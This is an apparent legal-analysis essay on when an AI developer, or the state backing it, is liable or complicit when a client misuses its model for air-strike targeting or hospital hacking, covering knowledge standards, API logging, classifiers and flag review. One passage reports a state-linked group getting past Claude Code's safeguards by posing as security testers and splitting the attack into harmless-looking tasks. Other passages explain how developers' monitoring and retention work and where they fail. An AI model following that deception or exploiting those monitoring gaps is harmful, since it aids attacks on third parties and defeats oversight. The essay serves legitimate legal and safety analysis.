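English law has the same general rule against liability for other people's wrongs, with an exception for those who create a danger that others then exploit. The Court of Appeal considered the scope of this exception in *Begum v Maran* (2021). A London company had helped arrange the sale of an old oil tanker, which passed through a buyer of scrap ships to a yard in Bangladesh notorious for unsafe work. A labourer fell from the ship and died, and his widow sued the London company. The judges refused to dismiss the claim because it was at least arguable that the company owed him a duty of care. The company could have chosen a buyer that would send the ship to a safer yard. The court did not decide whether the company was liable, but its ruling suggests that selling through an intermediary does not automatically protect a supplier that knows where the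 goods will end up.

In 2013 a court in The Hague ordered Frans van Anraat, the trader convicted over Iraq's mustard gas, to pay 25,000 euros each to a group of gas victims. The conviction made their case much easier, because they did not have to find out for themselves what he had sold and what he knew. D's victims would probably not have a criminal conviction to rely on.

If D has its headquarters in the Netherlands, a Dutch court must normally hear the claim. English and American judges may decline a case that another country's courts could handle better, though victims could object that they would not get a fair hearing in State M. Both English and Dutch courts usually apply the law of the country where the injury happened. In *Begum*, this rule threatened to bar the widow's claim, because Bangladeshi law gave her only a year to sue.

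### The victims of the air strikes

The families of those killed in month 10 could not easily sue State M abroad, because foreign states are generally immune from such claims. D does not share that immunity merely because State M was its client. If State H is the United States, the families can no longer use the ATS or bring a TVPA claim for aiding. The Anti-Terrorism Act would rarely help, because only US nationals and their estates, survivors and heirs can use it, it excludes injuries from acts of war, and a claim for aiding requires that a designated terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised the attack. The families would usually have to rely on US state tort law or the law of the country where the bombs fell.

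D would then argue that judges should not rule on what State M's air force did. In the United States, the act of state doctrine stops courts from invalidating a foreign government's official acts within its own territory, so it gives D little protection if the strikes hit a neighbouring country. The doctrine has limits even for acts at home. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to apply it in the BNP Paribas case, partly because genocide and mass rape cannot be valid official acts. The families would have to persuade a judge that the doctrine should not cover unlawful air strikes either.

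State H's role could also block the claim. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), the family of an American activist and several Palestinian families sued the maker of bulldozers that Israeli forces had used to demolish homes. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit because the US government had paid for the bulldozers, so the court would have had to question American foreign policy to rule against Caterpillar. A payment guarantee from State H might therefore protect D from the victims' suit, although it strengthens a claim of complicity against the state.

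English judges have been cautious about air strikes in particular. In 2014 the Court of Appeal refused to rule on whether British officials could lawfully pass intelligence to the United States for drone strikes in Pakistan, because doing so would have meant condemning American conduct. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court was more willing to examine foreign wrongdoing, and let the Libyan dissident Abdul-Hakim Belhaj sue over Britain's alleged part in his abduction and torture by other states. The strikes lie somewhere between the two cases, and English law does not clearly settle which one D's judge should follow.

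If the families overcome these objections, they still need evidence. D's logs could show what the intelligence unit asked for, and a court could order D to produce them. Only State M is likely to know whether officers chose a particular house from the ranking, and a foreign court cannot easily make State M's defence ministry answer.

### The victims of the hacking group

The hospitals and their patients would face fewer obstacles. A private gang has no immunity, its crimes are not acts of state, and a court could rule against D without condemning any government. D is also a more useful defendant than the hackers, whom the victims may never identify. The victims would sue D in State H, or perhaps at home if their own courts accept jurisdiction because the injury happened there.

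The strongest claims are for patients who were killed or injured because a hospital lost its systems, since negligence law protects people from physical harm more readily than from financial loss. A hospital might recover much less for the cost of new computers and cancelled operations. In the United States, the federal hacking statute lets some victims sue an intruder but does not mention civil liability for aiding one. A claim against D for aiding an intruder looks weak after the Supreme Court's treatment of the TVPA.

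For the period before month 6, D could say that the gang had deceived it by posing as a software firm. The victims would have to show that reasonable checks would have exposed the deception, and that a careful developer would have made them for an ordinary API account. From month 9, the dispute would be over how D responded to its own flag. The limit in *Thompson* might not help D, because the traffic could contain the network addresses of the hospitals the gang was about to attack. In that case, D could have warned those hospitals as well as closing the account.

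## How much a supplier or state must know

The same sale can be innocent, careless or criminal, depending on what the people behind it knew at the time. The rules on complicity and prevention set different thresholds, and lawyers describe these with six terms that are easy to confuse. Suppose a firm hires out a van and the customer uses it to rob a bank. The clerk who handed over the keys could have been in any of these positions:

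- Purpose means that the clerk wants to help the robbery, perhaps because the robber has promised him a share.
- Actual knowledge means that he is aware of the fact itself. The robber phones from the bank in the middle of the robbery to ask for the van for another day, and the clerk agrees.
- Near-certainty concerns something that has not happened yet. The customer has shown the clerk his gun and his plan for the next morning. The clerk would prefer that there were no robbery, but he has no real doubt that there will be one.
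- Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a strong suspicion. The clerk sees a mask and a floor plan of the bank, and tells a colleague not to ask about them so that he can later deny having known.
- Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law imputes to someone who lacked it but should have had it. The clerk suspects nothing, because he skipped the identity check that would have shown him a police warning about this customer.
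- Awareness of a serious risk can remain after every check. Police have warned that a gang is hiring vans in the town, and the clerk thinks there is a real chance that this customer belongs to it, but he has no way to find out.

The list runs roughly from the hardest standard to prove to the easiest, but the standards concern different things. Purpose concerns what a person wants, so it can exist even when success is unlikely. Milanovic (2021), in *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, gives the example of an untrained man who fires a rifle at someone 500 metres away. If he wants to kill that person and does, he is a murderer even though he expected to miss. Constructive knowledge concerns a failure to find out, while awareness of risk concerns a danger that remains even after careful enquiry. A rule can also combine these two by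 covering anyone who should have been aware of a serious risk, which is easier to prove than any standard on the list.

Near-certainty matters most in practice, because a supplier can rarely know for certain what a client will do. Milanovic points out that knowledge of another government's future conduct is always a prediction. Many legal systems treat a person as intending any result they foresaw as practically certain. In these systems, a man who blows up a train to kill one passenger also intends the deaths of the others, even if he is indifferent to them. The degree of certainty required is less clear. American intelligence analysts write "almost certain" for probabilities of 95 to 99 per cent and "very likely" for 80 to 95 per cent. Milanovic doubts that anyone can draw such a line for complicity, and suspects that judges will find knowledge more readily when the wrong is grave.

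### Article 16: knowledge or intent?

The text of Article 16 requires the helping state to act "with knowledge of the circumstances of the internationally wrongful act". The ILC's commentary adds that the state must give the aid "with a view to facilitating" the wrong, and that the relevant state organ must have "intended" to do so. Suppose State H extended its payment guarantee for Developer D's contract to protect D's revenue, although it knew that State M would use the model to select civilians for attack. State H would meet the knowledge requirement in the text but might not meet the intent requirement in the commentary, because it did not aim to help the attacks.

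Lawyers who think knowledge is enough rely on the text, which the ILC's members debate more thoroughly than the commentary. They also object that, under an intent requirement, an official who knowingly assisted a war crime could be guilty under customary criminal law while the official's state bore no responsibility. Lawyers who require intent read the text and the commentary together. They argue that a looser rule would discourage useful cooperation, for example against terrorism, and that states regularly help partners with poor records. According to Moynihan, most governments leaned towards requiring intent during the drafting, and the United States asked the ILC to make the requirement explicit and to construe it narrowly.

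In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the ICJ held that an accomplice to genocide must "at the least" act knowingly, but it left open whether intent is also required. Government lawyers, academics and other experts who met in Nottingham in January 2018 did not settle the question either. *Workshop on Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations* (Horvath and Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2018) records that one participant thought intent impossible to prove, while another found it easier to work with than knowledge.

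Moynihan concludes that Article 16 requires both knowledge and intent, but that a state has both if it is nearly certain that the recipient will use its help unlawfully, whether or not it wants that outcome. On this reading, State H is complicit when it extends the guarantee to protect D's revenue, and the two camps disagree much less than they appear to.

Milanovic reaches a similar result but treats the forms of fault as alternatives. A helping state is responsible in any of three situations:

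- It wants to facilitate the wrong, even if it is unsure that the wrong will happen.
- It is practically certain that the other state will commit the wrong and practically certain that its own aid will facilitate it.
- It lacks that certainty only because it deliberately avoided the relevant information.

The two readings seem to differ only where a state wants to help but is unsure whether the wrong will happen. Milanovic imagines a state that opens its airspace to an ally for an invasion that may never take place, and promises its support either way. On his reading, if the invasion goes ahead, the state is responsible because it meant to help, even though it had been unsure the invasion would happen. Moynihan treats knowledge as essential, so on that reading the same state might not be responsible.

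This agreement between two careful studies is persuasive, but it does not settle the law. The ILC never defined intent, and elsewhere in the same commentary it wrote of states acting "deliberately" or "knowingly". Milanovic presents the three situations as an argument about how lawyers should read the rule, not as a finding about customary law, because most states have said nothing about the mental element.

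Article 41(2), on help in maintaining the results of a serious breach, has no mental element, because the ILC assumed that other states would notice the breach. Milanovic objects that a state may know of an unlawful annexation without realising that its own aid helps to maintain it. State H could be in that position if it bought D's service for State M's postal ministry and the ministry moved the accounts to the annexed territory without telling H.

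### Wilful blindness and "should have known"

Moynihan and Milanovic both accept wilful blindness as sufficient under Article 16 but reject constructive knowledge. Moynihan recounts that during the drafting the Netherlands proposed making a state responsible if it "knows or should have known" the circumstances, but the ILC did not adopt the proposal. Scholars in the SHARES project at the University of Amsterdam have since revived the idea, relying partly on *Corfu Channel*. Milanovic replies that they misread the case. The ICJ inferred that Albania must have known about the mines, and so found that it did know. Under a constructive standard, Albania would have been responsible even if all its lookouts had been asleep.

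Another reason to reject the constructive standard is that it would probably lead states to help far fewer partners. Article 16 applies to every rule of international law, including those on trade and investment, so a state would have to investigate every possible breach by every partner it helped.

A state is not wilfully blind merely because it fails to make enquiries. Moynihan finds no duty under Article 16 to enquire before giving aid, and warns that public evidence may be disputed or may not have reached the government concerned. But if a state makes no enquiries despite credible evidence, a court may conclude that it was wilfully blind. A court judgment or a report by independent monitors on the ground would be much harder to ignore than a newspaper story that the client denies.

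In month 6 of the example contract, officials in State H might read the press report, doubt it and do nothing, which would be careless at most. If D's lawyers instead offer to show a minister what they have found, and the minister's office asks them not to send it, the office is deliberately trying to stay ignorant. Even then, on Milanovic's reading, a court would have to ask what the minister would have learned, because avoiding information counts as knowledge only if the information would have removed any real doubt. If State H could have asked only State M's defence ministry, which would have denied everything, its failure to ask would not meet this strict test.

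Constructive knowledge fits duties to prevent harm and the law of negligence, as in *Tarasoff*, better than it fits intentional wrongs, which require more. The substantial certainty that Justice Sotomayor looked for in the *Cox* copyright case is close to the near-certainty that Moynihan and Milanovic accept under Article 16.

### Lower thresholds for genocide and war

In *Bosnia v. Serbia*, the test for complicity was whether Serbia had supplied aid "in full awareness that the aid supplied would be used to commit genocide". For failure to prevent genocide, it was enough that Serbia knew of the serious danger or "should normally have been aware" of it. The second phrase plainly includes constructive knowledge, but the judges did not need to rely on it because they found that Serbia did know of the risk. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on how careless a state must be before a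 court finds that it should have known.

A state can breach the duty to prevent genocide more easily than the duty not to assist in it. Milanovic argues that it is reasonable to require more fault for complicity, because a state actively complicit in genocide is more to blame than one that failed to prevent it, and a finding of complicity harms the state more.

For serious violations of IHL, Milanovic proposes a lower threshold than that of Article 16. The proposal relies on the duty not to assist violations, which is much less controversial than the wider duty under Common Article 1 to stop other states from committing them. A state would breach the duty not to assist if it gave aid while aware that the client would more likely than not use it for a serious violation, and the aid then contributed to such a violation. A somewhat lower risk would probably be enough if it was clear or substantial,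 as in the ICRC's guidance on arms transfers. Under this rule, the supply is not unlawful when it takes place, and the state becomes responsible only once the aid contributes to a serious violation.

Case law gives some support for looking at risk. In 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for encouraging violations of IHL by giving the contras a manual on psychological operations, and considered it relevant whether unlawful acts were "likely or foreseeable". But that finding concerned encouragement, and the judges did not say what a supplier of weapons or money must know. Milanovic concedes that no binding authority sets the standard, but the proposal has fairly broad appeal. Even the experts at Nottingham who wanted a strict purpose test under Article 16 accepted a lower one for IHL.

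The choice of threshold would make a great difference to State H. In month 6, State H is unlikely to be practically certain that State M will use D's model to attack civilians, but it may well think this is more likely than not.

### The seller who only wants to be paid

Under customary criminal law, an accomplice must know that the help assists the crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in *Tadić* that awareness of the crime's essential elements was enough, as Coco notes. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute appears stricter because it refers to help given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. If an executive at D knows what the intelligence unit does but keeps its account open for the fees, the executive might therefore be guilty under customary law but not before the ICC.

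The statute's wording gives such a seller a good argument. Its drafters defined intent elsewhere to include awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events", so their choice of "purpose" for accomplices suggests they wanted something narrower. Some scholars read the provision more broadly and would convict an accomplice who was practically certain that the help would facilitate the crime. When Milanovic wrote in 2021, the ICC had not conclusively chosen between these readings.

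Even on the strict reading, some people who act for profit can be convicted. An accomplice need not share the perpetrator's criminal intent, so a seller can be guilty without wanting anyone to die. A person can also want to facilitate a crime in order to earn money. Suppose the intelligence unit will renew its contract only if the ranking identifies more of the civilians the unit wants to kill, and an engineer at D who knows this improves the ranking to secure the renewal. The engineer's ultimate motive is commercial, but the immediate purpose is to make the targeting work. A sales manager who earns the same fee whatever the unit does with the model has no such purpose and would probably escape conviction on the strict reading.

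Coco discusses an intelligence officer who oversees the development of an AI system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer recognises that the system is biased and could be misused but defends it on grounds of national security, and the government later uses it to round up members of the flagged group. The officer did not necessarily act with the purpose of assisting persecution, so Coco concludes that criminal responsibility for aiding and abetting would depend on whether the applicable law required that purpose.

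Article 25(3)(d), on contributions to a group's crime, fits this seller better because knowledge of the group's intention can replace purpose. However, the seller must know about the crime the group intends, and a vague sense that the client breaks the law would not be enough. According to Coco, someone who aims to further the group's criminal purpose may be guilty without knowing which crime will result.

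### General record, pattern or particular strike

A supplier might know that its client has a poor record in war, that the client is committing a certain type of violation, or that the client is about to bomb a certain house. D and State H will rarely know in advance that a particular house will be bombed, and the law does not require them to. In *Orić* the Yugoslavia tribunal held that an accomplice need not foresee "the place, time and number of the precise crimes". It is enough to know the general type and nature of the offences, and Milanovic sees no reason to require more when the accomplice is a state.

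Knowing that a recipient has a poor general record is not enough to make a state responsible under Article 16. Moynihan gives the example of a state that knowingly supplies certain weapons but does not know that the recipient will use them for deliberately indiscriminate attacks. Most commentators think this state lacks the necessary knowledge. If the recipient could have achieved its aim lawfully but chose an unlawful method, knowing the aim does not by itself make the assisting state responsible.

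A pattern of similar violations is usually the most useful evidence. Milanovic regards a partner's past behaviour in similar circumstances as probably the best guide to what it will do next, especially when the two states have worked together for years. A supplier may know about one kind of wrong but not another. In the Bosnian war, Belgrade may not have known of the plan for genocide at Srebrenica, but it was fully aware of earlier violations of international humanitarian law by the forces it supplied. Milanovic considers Serbia complicit in later violations of that sort, though no court has held this.

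Governments can still dispute whether several incidents form a pattern. In Campaign Against Arms Trade's challenge to British exports, the Court of Appeal held in 2019 that ministers had acted irrationally by not trying to decide whether Saudi Arabia's past air strikes in Yemen had broken international humanitarian law. The government then reviewed the strikes and concluded that any violations were isolated incidents, a conclusion Milanovic calls dubious.

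When a supplier provides general-purpose AI, a pattern of unlawful strikes establishes only part of what Article 16 requires. State H must also be practically certain that D's service will facilitate the next unlawful strike. This is fairly easy to establish when a state shares intelligence, because a partner determined to carry out an unlawful attack will almost inevitably use good targeting information. The ministry in State M, by contrast, can use D's model for supply manuals and choose its targets some other way. The press report in month 6 matters because it connects the model to the targeting. Without it, State H could know about the strikes without knowing whether D's model contributed to them.

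A helper may also know the facts but believe that the act is lawful. Milanovic argues that this belief is no excuse, so a state that assists an unlawful invasion is responsible even if both governments sincerely thought the invasion was legal. Moynihan, however, reads Article 16 as requiring knowledge of specific illegality, partly because it can be unclear which rules bind the recipient or how the recipient interprets them. This disagreement may matter less for air strikes, because whether a strike was lawful usually depends on facts such as who was in the building and what the commander expected, and State H is more likely to lack those facts than to misunderstand the law.

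### Whose knowledge counts

A state can know something only through the people who act for it, and their rank is not decisive. Moynihan writes that if a person whose acts are attributable to the state has the relevant knowledge, the state has it too. So if an attaché at State H's embassy learns that the intelligence unit is selecting civilians, State H would seem to know it too, even if the official who extends the payment guarantee does not.

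Milanovic looks mainly at the officials who decide on the aid or provide it. When government agencies do not share what they know, nobody may have seen the whole danger. On this view, combining what they know would turn a test of knowledge into a test of negligence. The attaché's report would then not make State H complicit through the guarantee, unless the official had arranged not to receive such reports. The report could still help to show that State H breached a duty to prevent, where it is enough that the state should have known. This approach seems better because finding a state complicit means accusing it of knowingly choosing to help, and here nobody made that choice.

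To rely on the flag in month 9 against State H, a claimant would need to show that D passed it on, for instance in a briefing or a compulsory report, or that the rules on attribution made D's conduct an act of State H. If State H had ordered D to supply the ministry, it could hardly deny that what D's staff learned while carrying out the order counted as its own knowledge, but it could if it had only licensed the sale. State H therefore has conflicting incentives. Under Article 16, it is safer if D tells it nothing, as long as it does not deliberately keep D quiet, but under a duty to prevent, a claimant can argue that it should have asked.

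National law determines what counts as D's knowledge as a company. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a US federal appeals court held that a company's knowledge is the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows everything. English law has no similar doctrine and has traditionally looked for fault in a person who counts as the company's "directing mind". Suppose one analyst at D has seen the flag and a colleague in sales knows that the account belongs to the intelligence unit. An American court might hold that D knew of the misuse, while an English court might not. Neither approach would be enough to convict either employee personally, because a prosecutor must prove what each of them knew.

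### The example contract

The table applies each standard to an unlawful strike that the model helps bring about. "Month 10" means the period after the strikes became public.

| Standard, and where it applies | Signing | Month 6 | Month 9 | Month 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (aiding and abetting at the ICC, strictly read) | No | No | No | No |
| Actual knowledge or near-certainty (Article 16, customary aiding and abetting) | No | No, on one press report | D: arguable. State H: no, unless D tells it | Yes for the past strikes; arguable for future ones |
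| Wilful blindness (Article 16) | No | Only if D or State H avoids evidence that would settle the matter | D: yes, if managers refuse to look at conclusive evidence. State H: only if it turns such evidence away | As in month 9, but harder to deny |
| Constructive knowledge of a serious risk (negligence, duties to prevent) | No, unless State M's record already pointed to it | Probably, for both | D: yes. State H: probably | Yes, for both |
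| Awareness of a serious risk (IHL, on Milanovic's proposal) | Probably not | Yes, for anyone who read the report and believed it | D: yes. State H: as in month 6 | Yes, for both |

Whether D knew enough at month 9 is only arguable, because the flag concerns the ranking and not the strikes. D may be quite sure that the unit is ranking civilian calls but unsure that officers will use the ranking to attack civilians, since an army can also search calls for lawful targets. Evidence that earlier strikes had followed the ranking and killed civilians would make D's position much worse.

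Knowledge that D or State H gains after the strikes cannot make them complicit in those strikes, but it can make them complicit through any help they give afterwards. They need not fear that ending their help will look like an admission of responsibility. Moynihan points out that a state may end its aid because its knowledge has changed, which does not imply that it was responsible before.

D has less room for doubt in the hacking variant. A ranked list of calls can serve a lawful attack, but someone who breaks into a hospital's network without permission has already committed the wrong, and traffic that records the break-in also shows the model's part in it. The remaining innocent explanation is that the hospital hired the supposed software firm to test its security, which D could check by phoning the hospital.

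## Whether monitoring an API gives the developer knowledge in law

In month 9 of the example contract, Developer D's monitoring flags traffic from State M's defence ministry. The flag may be one unread entry in a database of thousands, most of them false alarms. But the ministry's requests have passed through D's servers since the contract was signed, so the victims' lawyers could argue that D had the evidence all along. That argument depends on what developers record, who reads it, and how the law treats information that a company has but has not looked at.

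### What developers record and who reads it

Monitoring usually begins with a log. By default, OpenAI keeps a log of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI reasonably needs the log to protect its services or other people. The log can contain the client's prompts, the model's answers and the results of automated checks. Anthropic normally keeps no conversations from its API, according to its *API and data retention*, but clients who want its most capable models must accept 30 days of storage.

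Evidence can be lost if a developer stores traffic only briefly. Suppose D kept the ministry's traffic for 30 days and did nothing to preserve it after the press report in month 6. When the flag appeared in month 9, D's analysts could look back only to month 8.

Classifiers then score the prompts and answers, some in real time. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which describes how OpenAI monitors its chatbot ChatGPT, also lists models that reason about content, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with known prohibited ones.

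Other checks follow an account over time. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, uses software to search for recurring signs of abuse. The software may then select a sample of the client's prompts and answers for review by another AI model and, if necessary, by Microsoft employees. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, classifiers can detect some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by comparing many requests.

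By default, no Anthropic employee can read these stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. In a lawsuit, that log could be evidence of who read which conversations and when. OpenAI's reviewers assess a flagged conversation by considering its context and the user's past behaviour, then dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

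Developers may keep flagged material for much longer. Anthropic may store it for up to two years, and its *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a limit of seven years for the classifiers' scores. After two years, a developer with these rules could still have proof that its system had flagged a text, but no record of the text itself.

Many business clients do not want the developer to keep their data. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer does not store prompts or answers after it has processed a request. Automated checks still run, but OpenAI makes these clients responsible for ensuring that their own users follow its rules. If D had sold State M such a contract, the defence ministry would have been responsible for its own intelligence unit's compliance. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a client for particular models to investigate severe risks, but it must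 first notify the client in writing, which would give a client that was misusing the model time to switch to another supplier.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a compromise called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that software compares related requests while the text stays in storage that the client controls, or that only the client can decrypt. OpenAI learns the type and severity of any alert, but its staff do not see the text unless the client shares it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company is also introducing an option that lets clients keep monitoring data in their own cloud.

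| Arrangement | What remains after a request | What the developer's staff can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | Prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days | Content under review for abuse |
| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | Prompts and answers, for at least 30 days | Flagged content, with each access logged |
| Zero retention at OpenAI | Nothing, apart from images flagged as possible child abuse | Only those images |
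| Private Safety Processing | Content that the client controls or encrypts | The type and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Content that Microsoft stores for abuse review | Nothing; Microsoft's reviewers can read flagged content |
| Isolated network (Claude Gov) | Whatever the client keeps | Nothing |

### State-linked misuse that developers have found

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and over the next ten days investigated its extent, banned accounts, and notified victims and the authorities. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a security company carrying out defensive tests, and they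 had divided the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The case closely resembles the hacking variant of the example contract, and it suggests that a developer can detect misuse disguised in this way by looking at many requests together.

In its October 2025 threat report, OpenAI described ChatGPT accounts that it had banned and linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare the travel of Uyghurs and other "high-risk" people with police records. OpenAI learned of the plan through monitoring, but it could not tell from the request alone whether anyone went on to build the system.

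The developers chose which cases to publish, so the reports show that monitoring can find state-linked misuse but not how much goes undetected. Neither case involved a government that had openly bought access under a contract, as State M did. A ministry that signs in its own name is easier to identify than a hacker who hides their identity, but its requests are harder to judge because much of what an army does is lawful.

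### From stored data to knowledge

The argument that D knew what its servers contained has four premises:

1. D holds the data that show the misuse.
2. A reasonable reviewer would see the misuse in the data.
3. The law treats D as knowing what that reviewer would have seen.
4. Imputed knowledge of this kind is enough to breach the duty in question.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. Whether D holds the data depends largely on the contract. D holds the data from an ordinary API account, at least for a month, but never holds data from an isolated network. Under zero retention, D's classifiers score the text as it passes through D's computers, but nothing remains for a reviewer to read. D chose to offer zero retention, but hospitals and banks have good reasons to ask for it, so the choice is weak evidence of bad faith.

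### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A supplier can also learn about misuse without reading the client's data. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported allegations that the Israeli military was using Azure to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had reportedly begun doing this in 2022. According to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025. In May, after an internal review, Microsoft had said that, based on everything it knew, it had kept its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

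Microsoft announced a new review on 15 August. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had never opened the defence ministry's content. The investigators instead read Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that supported parts of the report, including information about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI subscriptions.

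At least some of those records must have existed before The Guardian published anything, but the storage figures do not show that Microsoft already knew in July. A very large amount of data might be backups, video or maps, and the quantity became suspicious only after others had alleged what it contained. Smith thanked The Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. The emails could be more damaging if any showed that employees had discussed the purpose of the storage with the unit.

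D's promise not to read the ministry's prompts would therefore not protect it completely. Its invoices might show a sudden rise in use, and its support staff might have helped the intelligence unit to set up the ranking. A reviewer who had read the press report in month 6 could check both without opening any intercepted calls.

### What a flag proves

Suppose that D handles 10 million requests and 100 of them violate its rules. Its classifier detects 95 per cent of the violating requests and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. The figures are invented, but any system that looks for rare events has the same difficulty. This one produces 95 true flags and about 50,000 false ones, so the chance that a particular flag is correct is

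95 ÷ (95 + 50,000) ≈ 0.19 per cent, or about 1 in 527.

The flag is still informative, because the chance of misuse was only 1 in 100,000 before the classifier ran. But a reasonable reviewer who saw only the flag would conclude that it was probably a mistake. At two minutes each, reading all the flagged requests would take one person about 1,670 hours, or roughly a year of work.

Repeated flags on one account can prove much more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send 100 each, and one account sends all the violating requests. That account receives about 95 flags, while an innocent account receives half a flag on average. If false alarms occurred at random, only about 16 innocent accounts would receive five or more flags, and it would be extremely unlikely for any to receive ten. A reviewer who sorted the accounts by number of flags would find the offender at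 the top.

However, one false alarm makes others more likely. A classifier that mistakes one military supply list for attack planning will probably make the same mistake with the next list. If it wrongly flags a tenth of a defence ministry's ordinary requests, 100 innocent requests will produce about ten flags. Chat software also often resends the earlier conversation with each new message, so a single alarming sentence can cause a flag every time. Ten flags may therefore amount to one piece of evidence, and a lawyer who treated them as ten independent pieces would greatly exaggerate what D had reason to believe.

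Evidence from another source is more useful than more flags of the same sort. After the press report in month 6, a careful analyst might think any given request from the ministry had a 1 in 10 chance of belonging to the ranking of civilian calls. With the error rates above, one flag raises that chance to about 95 per cent. If the classifier wrongly flags a tenth of all military text, the chance rises only to about 51 per cent. The analyst could remove much of the remaining doubt by reading a few of the flagged prompts.

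The premise about the reasonable reviewer therefore holds when the reviewer reads flagged text from an account already under suspicion, but not when the reviewer sees only an isolated score. Even a reviewer who recognises the ranking may be unable to tell whether State M's officers will use it to attack civilians.

### When the law imputes what a reviewer would have seen

A classifier's score may not count as anyone's knowledge. Companies know things through people, and even the American doctrine that adds up what different employees know requires each part to be known by some employee. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the judges examined the programmer's state of mind. The case concerned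 contracts, so it is only an analogy, but it suggests that by building a detector for unlawful surveillance, D's engineers showed they knew such misuse was possible, not that they knew State M was doing it.

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers hosting services, which store information for their users. It forbids states to impose a general duty on these services to monitor what they store or to actively search for illegal activity. A host is not liable for a user's illegal content if it does not know about the content and acts quickly once it finds out. In a claim for damages, the host also loses this protection if it is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent.

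The EU Court of Justice explained the last condition in *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), a trade mark dispute under an earlier version of the rules. The court asked whether a "diligent economic operator" aware of the same facts should have identified the illegality. The host could have learned those facts through its own investigation or from a complaint. In a 2021 case involving YouTube, the same court held that a host's general awareness that people use its service for illegal content is not enough.

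Under this test, a court imputes to the host the obvious conclusion from facts it knows, but not the facts themselves. A host that has read a detailed complaint cannot claim to have missed the obvious inference, but it is not assumed to have known about a page no employee had seen. If a court applied the same approach to D, an unopened flag would not be enough to establish knowledge, but once an analyst had read both the flagged traffic and the press report, D could no longer claim to have missed the connection.

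D may not be a hosting service, because its model produces new text rather than only storing what the client supplied. Files and conversations that the client saves on D's servers are closer to hosting. The Digital Services Act only limits liability that arises under other laws. If D failed the diligent operator test, it would lose a defence, but victims would still have to show that some other rule made D liable.

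### Where imputed knowledge is enough

Most complicity rules require more than imputed knowledge, so an unread flag is not enough under Article 16 or under the customary and American rules on aiding and abetting. D's records could still help prove complicity by showing what someone at D had read, or that a manager had told analysts not to open the ministry's flags.

Imputed knowledge can be enough for a duty to prevent, as the ICJ accepted for genocide in *Bosnia v. Serbia*. But that duty binds State H, which does not have D's logs. If State M were using the model to prepare a genocide, a claimant would have to show that State H should have asked D about the account and would have learned something from the answer. That would be plausible after the press report in month 6. Before that report, State H had no more reason to ask about this account than about any other.

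Negligence fits the argument best, because it applies to D directly and depends on what a careful developer would have known. A court could use other developers' published procedures to judge how careful D was. If those developers normally investigate clusters of flags within days, D would struggle to explain leaving one unread for a month. The victims would still have to persuade the court that D owed a duty of care to people whom its client might harm. That question is now before a federal court in California in the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge.

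### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at a secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*).

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of the company, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers banned it but decided not to contact the police because they found no "credible and imminent planning". The Wall Street Journal reported that Van Rootselaar had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence and that employees had debated calling the police, according to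 IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria for police referrals more flexible, because a user might not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the first account to the police if it discovered the account today. Work on those criteria had begun several months before the letter, so the victims' lawyers could ask why nobody had re-examined recent bans.

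Victims' families filed the first seven lawsuits, and people who had been at the school announced 30 more in September. The province of British Columbia sued later that month. All the cases are in federal court in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The victims and families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. One complaint alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to the police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. British Columbia alleges that the company's leaders overruled their staff, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

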